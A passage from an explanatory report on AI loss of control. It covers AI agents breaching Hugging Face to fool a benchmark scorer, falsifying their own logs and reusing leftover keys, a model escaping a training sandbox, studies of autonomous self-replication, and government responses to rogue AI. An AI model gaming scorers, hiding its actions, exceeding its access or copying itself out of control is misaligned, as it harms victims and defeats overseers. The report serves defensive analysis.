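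The outside investigation depended on a supplier too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried it out with Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 records of agents' runs. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", because there was so much material. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, supplied the records and gave them the computing credits, of which they used about $400,000. It could also remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment, and says that the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. It also admits it worried, while drafting, that the report might discourage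 other companies from inviting investigators in. The investigation was still very valuable and corrected part of the story, but nobody could have carried it out without OpenAI's consent.

### New monitoring and a second escape

Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been more than enough time under the new rules, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. With the 30-minute limit described earlier, a dangerous run should stop within about an hour of detection.

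The claim is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find when it checked them. For its review of the incident, the company had improved their ability to find exactly the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. METR's outside investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so it did not check the claim. An alert alone is also not enough to prevent a break-in. OpenAI had one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue. The rule that staff must pause when in doubt addresses that mistake more directly than better monitors would.

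This kind of monitoring also relies on models writing down what they are really doing. The agents in July were remarkably open about this, even when planning to deceive the automated scorer. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the risk and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their goals.

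The new measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, less than a month after the technical report, a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. During the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was not satisfied that it would stay within its permissions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

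OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better for a company to discover such flaws in its own tests than to learn of them from a victim. The result also suggests that no barrier of this kind will stay secure without constant testing.

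Since November, OpenAI has also described a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A faster shutdown system would have made little difference on 27 June, when nobody gave an order, or on 19 July, when staff took more than five hours to start stopping the tests. Jobs now also stop automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This change is more useful because the most urgent cases no longer depend on a human decision.

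Legal action has been slower. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Such action comes far too late to contain an intrusion, but it may give developers a stronger reason to prevent the next one.

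### Why these agents were easy to catch

METR found that most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were trying to learn how the ExploitGym benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face and OpenAI had first concluded that the agents broke in to steal the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within four hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the work. But they had read about the benchmark online and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

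This aim made the agents conspicuous. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the shared message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously.

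The agents encrypted material, and Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoys. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found altered entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small tests. But the agents' main target was the scorer. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that a typical example of the worst cases was a code submission with a misleading description.

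The published accounts show some power-seeking in the sense used here. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access that might be useful to the group. The accounts do not show agents trying to survive the end of the test or to gain lasting power. But on 19 July, a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to a server. This did not require any agent to want to survive, and a defender who assumes that the danger ends with each run would miss this risk.

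The case is strong evidence that outside defences can catch a misaligned model when it attacks quickly and on a large scale, but it provides much less evidence about quieter behaviour. On 26 May, agents had used exposed credentials to set up a repository and small applications on Hugging Face's own site. Hugging Face's July disclosure does not mention this, and it seems to have come to light through OpenAI's later review. The same review found that agents had used accounts on four other services during the July attack. The victims Anthropic contacted after its own models' intrusions, described earlier, had also been unaware of them. We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases, because undiscovered intrusions are never recorded. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if society catches the noisy incidents and misses many of the quieter ones.

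Hugging Face's detector worked by connecting many suspicious signals. A model that took a handful of actions over several months, using valid credentials, would give it far fewer signals to connect. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. That may be too pessimistic, but even without becoming much more capable, models would be harder to catch than these were if they had a reason to hide from people as well as from a scorer.

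The agents sent commands to machines all over the internet, but the models themselves ran on OpenAI's computers. This was another weakness, because OpenAI could end the agents' activity by stopping its tests. Stopping the tests would not stop copies running on computers of their own.

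## Escaped copies that pay for their own computing

If a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, the copies would not have a company paying for their computing. To keep running, they would have to rent machines or use other people's without permission, and either would leave traces that defenders could find.

METR, which helped to investigate the July incident, had described this danger in November 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In outline, it has four steps:

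1. A copy of a capable model comes to run outside its developer's control, through theft, open release or self-exfiltration.
2. The copy obtains money and computing.
3. It uses them to run more copies, which do the same.
4. The growing population resists removal by spreading out and concealing where it runs.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication by sufficiently capable agents. Hardware looked harder to get than money, because an AI agent has no legal identity, while a small share of existing online fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But METR expected capable agents to get past basic customer checks. After talking to experts, it also thought competent agents could probably hide most of their computing.

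In 2025, METR considered it very unlikely that incremental improvements on OpenAI's GPT-5 would produce the precursors of rogue replication, unless progress departed dramatically from its trend.

### From separate skills to whole cycles

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the component skills with RepliBench, a benchmark it published in 2025. Its 20 task families cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money and computing, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 when it had ten attempts at each task.

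AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the evaluations and shows that scores rose quickly. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did best at simplified versions of tasks for getting money and computing, including passing a provider's identity checks. They struggled to install copies and to keep access to the machines. METR had also thought that getting money would be easier, but AISI's results suggested that survival was the main obstacle, at least for the models of 2025.

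RepliBench tested each skill separately, but completing a chain of steps is harder than completing any one of them. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and one failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI therefore thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a study of the whole cycle, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model on it. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded, excluding those in which the model refused.

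| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a freely available Qwen model instead. A misaligned model might gain little from copying another model unless that model shared its aims. But the smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

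The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of the protective layers that a real company would use, and the researchers told the agents where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that an agent can break into and that have suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Such servers are still a small fraction of those on the internet.

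In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether a model could spread across much less powerful hardware, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, could complete the whole cycle in simplified tests, as could stronger models. If small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

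In five runs, GLM-5.2 had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model to eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four runs and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the study. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) mentions that the tests left out some security steps. Critics also object that the experiments do not show self-replication, because the model in charge ran elsewhere (collected in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). This is a good objection to the claim that GLM-5.2 could itself run on a television box, but it is less reassuring about whether a capable model could leave copies of smaller models on the machines it reaches.

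*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, is more sceptical and calls the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". It considered only two studies of this capability, both from 2025 and one of them RepliBench, so it is out of date on whether models can complete a replication cycle. Its other criticism was that neither study had shown replication continuing without human help through a realistic series of obstacles. This still holds, because the 2026 experiments didn't require a copy to pay for its own computing or survive a determined effort to remove it.

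AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt this by the end of 2025. In an earlier experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. The behaviour seems to need particular circumstances, which developers can't easily list in full beforehand.

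Some safeguards meant to work before a copy escapes have become less strict. Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger a higher level of protection under its safety policy, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. The first of METR's steps has also become less of an obstacle for models that anyone can download. AISI finds that GLM-5.2 and another open model perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. More therefore depends on what happens after a copy escapes.

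### When a population grows and when it shrinks

Suppose that each copy makes *b* new copies a day, and that each has a probability *d* of removal on any given day. The mean life of a copy is then 1/*d* days. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the expected number after *t* days is

N(t) = N₀ × exp((b − d)t)

The population grows if *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks if *b* is smaller. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a month, so *b* is 1/30. If copies last 21 days on average, *d* is 1/21 and the population halves in about 49 days. If they last 60 days, it doubles in about 42 days. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

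| Mean life of a copy | Change in the population | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | halves every 18 days | fewer than 1 |
| 21 days | halves every 49 days | about 5 |
| 30 days | steady | 1,000 |
| 60 days | doubles every 42 days | about 440,000 |
| 90 days | doubles every 31 days | about 3.3 million |

No real population of copies would follow the last rows for long, because it would run out of money or suitable machines. But the table shows that modestly faster removal can change the outcome. Defenders are losing badly if they take 60 days to find a copy, but winning if they take 21 days.

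Early action also helps because defenders may happen to remove a small number of copies before they multiply. If copies last 60 days on average, a single escaped copy and all its descendants have a 50% chance (*d*/*b*) of eventually disappearing this way. For ten copies, the chance is about 0.1% if the removals are independent.

The assumption of one new copy a month may be far too low or too high. In Palisade's tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so the work of copying is hardly a constraint. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that a company takes to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed every copy as soon as they detected it, copies would last about 14 days on average, and each would have to make about two new copies a month, each on another machine, to keep the population steady. Its ability to do so would depend on money and on the supply of badly protected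 machines.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a population of copies on small devices might double within days. If it doubled every five days when nobody removed any copies, for example, defenders would have to cut the average copy's lifetime to about a week just to stop the growth. Owners of cheap television boxes are unlikely to remove copies that quickly.

### Fewer new copies, faster removal

Rent is the most basic limit on *b* for copies that don't steal their computing. Air and colleagues put the price of the single processor that ran the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 a month. A copy would need to earn twice that to start one new copy a month and pay its first month's rent. Their largest Qwen model needed two chips of a more expensive kind, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair, or $3,600 to $5,760 a month. A frontier model may cost much more. A competent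 criminal business could afford nearly all of this, but copies would need a steady income and somewhere to keep the money.

Identity checks by cloud providers lower *b* by making a new machine harder to rent. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. A copy that passed for an American customer would have fallen outside the proposal, and RepliBench suggests that models are fairly good at passing simple versions of such checks. The checks are still worth having, because a false identity that takes time and money to create, and sometimes fails, reduces the number of new copies even if the checks stop no copy permanently. If the checks halved *b* in the 60-day case, the population would stop growing.

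Payment controls may do more. If a bank or payment company freezes a copy's account, the copy cannot buy another machine or pay for the one it has, so the freeze both lowers *b* and raises *d*. Payment controls work best against income from fraud, because victims complain. A copy that sold honest programming work under a false name would give a bank less reason to investigate, but it would still need customers who never asked whom they were paying.

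Patching servers lowers *b* for copies that run on stolen computing, because it leaves them fewer machines to spread to. The flaws in Palisade's test servers were common ones that owners can fix. Stronger models will find flaws that nobody has patched, so this defence will probably weaken as attackers become more capable.

Defenders raise *d* mainly by getting hosts to shut down accounts after a victim or a security company reports suspicious activity. This requires that somebody notice the copy, that the report reach someone who will act on it, and that the host be able to tell a rogue model from a legitimate customer. Large data transfers and heavy GPU use can reveal a copy, but both are routine at companies that work with AI.

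Detection may also get worse. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could spot a loss of control from public information, expects early power-seeking to leave obvious traces, but a more capable agent might learn to leave fewer. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection has already fallen behind what the agents can do. If so, the value of *d* that defenders measure on one year's clumsy copies will be too optimistic for the next year's copies.

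Even if defenders prevented every new copy, the population would shrink only as fast as they removed existing ones. With a mean life of 60 days, it would take 42 days to halve. Raising the removal rate, *d*, has no such limit, but preventing new copies is often easier because a few cloud and payment companies can change their rules for everyone, whereas removal has to happen one machine at a time.

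A relatively small number of neglected machines can keep the population of copies growing even when defenders act quickly everywhere else. Suppose that 90% of copies last 14 days and the other 10%, on machines that nobody looks after, last 200. Most copies disappear within a couple of weeks, so the defenders' statistics look good. But the mean life is nearly 33 days, so the population grows if each copy makes one new copy a month.

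### The Conficker worm

Conficker, a worm that began to spread among Windows computers in November 2008, is a useful test of how well society removes copies of unwanted software. A month earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm first used, but millions of owners had not installed it. Estimates of the number of infected computers in January 2009 ranged from about 9 million to 15 million.

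The response to the Conficker worm was unusually good. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that run the internet's domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group. Infected machines looked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day, and the group registered or blocked those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. When the creators released a version that could choose from 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, the group persuaded the managers of more than 100 national and other top-level domains to help. The creators largely lost the use of the network of infected machines.

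Cleaning the machines went much less well. The Working Group called this its biggest failure in its *Lessons Learned* report. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the group took over the addresses. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference, and the infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced machines running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm no one controlled was not worth the effort of removing.

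The number of infected machines fell from 9 or 15 million to about 1 million in six years, so it halved only every 18 to 23 months. If the worm reinfected few machines, an infected one stayed infected for more than two years on average. If copies of an AI model lasted that long and each made one new copy a month, their number would double about every three weeks.

The comparison is too pessimistic in some ways. Conficker ran unnoticed on almost any Windows computer, and the owner paid for the electricity. A frontier model needs scarce and expensive chips, whose owners have a strong reason to notice when someone else is using them. The small devices in Anthropic's study are more like Conficker's hosts, but they are poorly suited to running a capable model. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers spread a model of 26 billion parameters over 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (short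 pieces of text) a second, so an answer of 400 tokens would take about 17 minutes. Kimwolf, a real network of more than two million hijacked devices, would have given such a model about as much computing as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while large AI data centres have tens of thousands of them.

In other ways the comparison is too optimistic. Conficker depended on its creators for new instructions, so defenders could disable it by cutting one line of communication. When defenders closed off the old addresses, human programmers had to write a new version of the worm. A model can plan wherever it runs, so each copy could look for another approach by itself. In the Anthropic study, the success rate for setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% to as much as 84% when later generations inherited what earlier ones had learned. Copies with more computing can also do more work and may become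 more capable as a group, a feedback that no worm had.

The strongest models are the most adaptable but also the hardest to find hardware for, while the models that can run almost anywhere are slow and make more mistakes. This tradeoff reduces the risk somewhat for now, but small models are improving fast, and the hardware limits that defenders now count on will matter less each year.

### How small the population can get

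Removal probably becomes faster as a population grows, because more copies mean more victims, more complaints and a stronger case for an organised response. Once the copies are few and do little harm, providers and police turn to other work, and *d* falls. In the model, the population would then settle at the size where removal balances copying, which may be small but need not be zero. Judging by Conficker, the effort can run out while a great many machines are still infected.

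At the rate in the 21-day case, a steady effort takes 16 months to reduce 1,000 copies to about one, assuming every copy is equally easy to find. Defenders may be unable to detect a copy that lies dormant, making no transfers and paying nobody, until it starts again.

Some copies might also be protected by a company or a government. A company might keep a copy because it is useful or profitable, perhaps without knowing what it is, and a government might keep one to study or to use against a rival. Abuse reports do nothing if the host ignores them. Suppose that 50 copies are protected, that every copy, protected or not, places one new copy a month on ordinary machines, and that copies there last 21 days. If takedowns continued at that rate, the population on ordinary machines would settle at about 117, because the protected copies would keep replacing those removed. Cloud providers and banks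 could reduce that number by making new copies harder to place, but eliminating the population would require the protectors to give up their own copies, which would take legal or diplomatic action.

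## Responding to a rogue AI: a wargame and three last resorts

If copies of a misaligned model spread too far for hosts, banks and police to remove them, national governments would have to decide what to do. RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed that decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise.

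### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run took two hours and involved 11 to 14 people. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the national security advisor. RAND asked them to assume that technology and world politics had changed little since spring 2025, when the runs began.

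At the start of the first turn, attackers have taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, the government has confirmed that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

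Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, including former deputy secretaries, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between groups, from all officials in the fourth to one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, in the third. Smith and colleagues pool the results, so we can't tell whether the officials chose differently from the analysts.

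Participants' preferred response depended above all on who they thought was attacking. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require even closer cooperation, because China and the United States would have to lock down their networks quickly to stop it spreading. The government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Every group discussed who was responsible, and several people in each wanted the government to invest in faster ways of finding out.

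The participants had reason to worry about speed. Identifying the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion took a week, the same as the gap between the wargame's two turns. Participants also said they would be more inclined to act aggressively if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. A government in that position could feel pressure to use force before it knew whom to target.

Some measures made sense whoever the attackers were. Participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might have been compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures are the exercise's best support for societal resilience, because a government could start on them during the first turn without risking a war with the wrong enemy.

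Every group also wanted to switch off infected machines, but doubted that the government could do so selectively. Participants did not know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of the machines, and some manufacturers are abroad. Some participants wanted physical off switches, since an electronic command might not work on a compromised machine. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. The security concern is serious, because anyone who gained control of a national set of off switches could use them to cause a blackout.

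In the second turn, all the groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a channel to China set up before the crisis. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communication networks they would need for any of this. Two groups discussed the public's role, and neither reached agreement. Some people wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the response depended on.

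Many participants thought that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence that it would be, because RAND wrote both turns in advance. Nothing participants did in the first turn could stop the agents from spreading before the second, and no team played the AI to test whether a proposed countermeasure would work. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would find they lacked. RAND plans further runs in which participants may have rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the original ones could show how much these advantages change participants' advice.

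### Electromagnetic pulse

Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, has also studied the kind of weapon the participants were asking for. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three measures that could in principle reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Such measures would be considered only in an extreme case, and Vermeer assumes one in which an AI has spread globally, or soon will, and threatens both human well-being and the survival of the US government.

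The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding far above the ground creates a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its peak, the fastest part of the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. A bigger bomb would not help much, because the field levels off around this strength.

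Buildings would protect much of the equipment inside them. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, so the same antenna would receive only about 50 volts. Large data centres, the most obvious targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

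Covering enough area would also be difficult. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

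A pulse might still cut off an AI's electricity, since power lines are more vulnerable than well-shielded computers. But hospitals, water companies and the people trying to fight the AI would lose power too. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover before its opponents did.

Only the US president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and could do so without any foreign government's agreement. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might retaliate. To prevent this, the president would have to convince them in advance that the target was an AI, but the exercise suggests that the president's own advisers might struggle to establish that. Vermeer doubts that the conditions for using a pulse could all be met. If the authorities knew which data centres the AI was using, they could do less harm by cutting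 power to them.

### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop a rogue AI from copying itself further and keep its copies from coordinating. The internet has no single off switch, so Vermeer examines three ways to disrupt it.

| Method | Who would have to cooperate | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routing information that networks use to find one another | Nearly all of the large backbone networks, most of them probably outside the United States | Routes through smaller and private networks |
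| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run the root servers | Numerical addresses, and stored copies of the records |
| Physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

The domain name system is probably the easiest part of the internet for the United States to shut down. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters on US territory, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the root servers went offline, most name lookups would fail after about a day, once stored records expired. But a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead of names, so the shutdown might harm people more than the AI.

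The backbone networks are harder to control. The US government could not simply give orders to foreign companies, and if routes suddenly disappeared, automatic systems would probably detect the change and start to reverse it. Physical disconnection would be more robust, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though the rest would take other routes.

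A partial shutdown could still help, because copying a large model takes far more capacity than sending it a message. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but about 93 days at a megabit per second. A network that slow would nearly stop a large model from spreading, though copies already in place could still exchange short instructions.

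The damage to society would begin at once, because industrial control systems, payments, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all use the internet. None of the methods would remove copies of the AI, so people would have to organise the removal without the internet, possibly for months. Vermeer's paper is therefore a good argument for giving response teams radios and other communications that don't depend on public networks, as one group in the exercise wanted.

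### AI against AI

The third option is to release AI tools that fight the rogue AI on the computers it occupies. Vermeer describes two kinds, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. In the earlier population model, the vermin would slow the rogue AI's copying and the hunter/killer would speed up the removal of copies.

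Both would have to break into other people's computers and adapt faster than the rogue AI. The vermin would also take computing power from everyone else who needed it. A built-in kill switch would let people remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

The hunter raises a harder problem, because it has to be powerful enough to win and still obey people. The restrictions that keep it under control might make it lose to a rogue AI that has none. Vermeer sees one large advantage for the hunter. Its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. That could make up for the restrictions. But if defenders built the hunter from a close relative of the rogue model, it might share the same wrong aims, and they could then face two rogue AIs.

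Any government with a capable enough model could release such a tool without asking anyone, although the tool would enter computers in nearly every country. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative.

He suggests combining the three in layers, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and a pulse only if everything else fails. But defence in depth requires layers that at least leave one another intact, and these may not. A hunter reaches its targets through the internet, so a shutdown would cut it off from them. A pulse might damage the data centres that gave the hunter its advantage.

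Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, so preventing such a crisis is essential. His conclusion is persuasive for the options he studied, but he deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and measures that need long coordination with other countries. He thinks governments would have to rely heavily on rapid action with partners, and that planning before a crisis could make this possible. His results are therefore much stronger evidence against a single dramatic remedy than against response in general.

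### Matching the response to the incident

Most incidents would call for something milder than a last resort. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for choosing a response. It is not independent of Vermeer's paper, which Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed and draws on. Very few people have written about what to do after control is lost.

Gruetzemacher starts from the strict definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless and only resilience built beforehand can help. If it is extremely costly, a plan is essential, and its form should depend on whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental.

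In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to people's responses. Gruetzemacher recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. More senior officials would authorise each successive step and keep it in place until they had verified that it was safe to relax it.

An accidental loss of control involves no adversary. For example, trading systems might react to one another too fast for people to intervene, or institutions might gradually become too dependent on AI to turn it off. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply, or similar devices in nuclear reactors and electricity grids. If a breaker is compromised, it should disconnect the system by default.

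Three classes of severity determine how far the response should go.

| Class | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing beyond a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, closed environments, human checkpoints |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing, international action | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting national networks, limits on computing |
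| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

The July intrusion would have needed only Class 0 measures, because OpenAI could end it by stopping its own tests. Escaped copies on thousands of machines could require Class 1 measures. Gruetzemacher describes an intermediate case, the "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a very capable model has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable machines. Less disruptive measures can still work then, if anyone notices the escape. AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, as Axios reported in September.

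Gruetzemacher suggests moving up to the next class of measures when the incident has done about as much damage as those measures would. This is sensible when damage grows slowly. If it grows fast, a government that waited for that point would suffer the damage from the AI and then roughly the same amount again from its own shutdown. It would do better to act on the damage it expects, but that requires forecasting what the AI will do, and in the exercise nobody knew the agents' goals.

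The framework also requires officials to know whether they are facing an adversary or an accident. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that leaving detection and verification out of his study is a limitation. A Class 2 shutdown would need extremely confident verification, which he accepts may not come quickly. Robot Insurgency suggests that leaders would get stuck at this point. Circuit breakers avoid some of the difficulty because they can trip when a network behaves dangerously, whatever the reason. But a false alarm that shut down a country's electricity would itself be a catastrophe, so Gruetzemacher generally advises against circuit breakers for Class 2.

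### Containing the AI, then removing it

Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment and neutralisation. Containment takes away what an AI system needs to operate, which he lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He thinks an AI would need all five to function globally, although it could survive locally on fewer. This stage only has to stop the AI from acting freely, so the AI may still exist.

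Neutralisation removes the threat before people restore what they have turned off. If they skip this step, the AI may soon recover. Suppose containment reduces 1,000 copies to 10 and the government then lifts its restrictions. If the number doubles every 42 days, as in the earlier example of copies that last 60 days, there will be 1,000 again in about nine months. The surviving copies may also have learned from the first attempt.

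An accident may be easy to neutralise, because engineers might only need to disable whatever made the systems interact badly and then restart them in a restricted safe mode. But an adversary might leave dormant copies behind or try to persuade the people sent to remove it. Gruetzemacher would therefore use Vermeer's hunters and vermin mainly at this stage. They could not cut off an AI's power or network connections as quickly as a direct shutdown could.

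The surest method is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely, or to replace the network and computing equipment altogether. He thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage has been close to existential. After months of quiet, a dormant AI would look the same as one that had gone, and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect everything.

### Would resilience make leaders readier to act?

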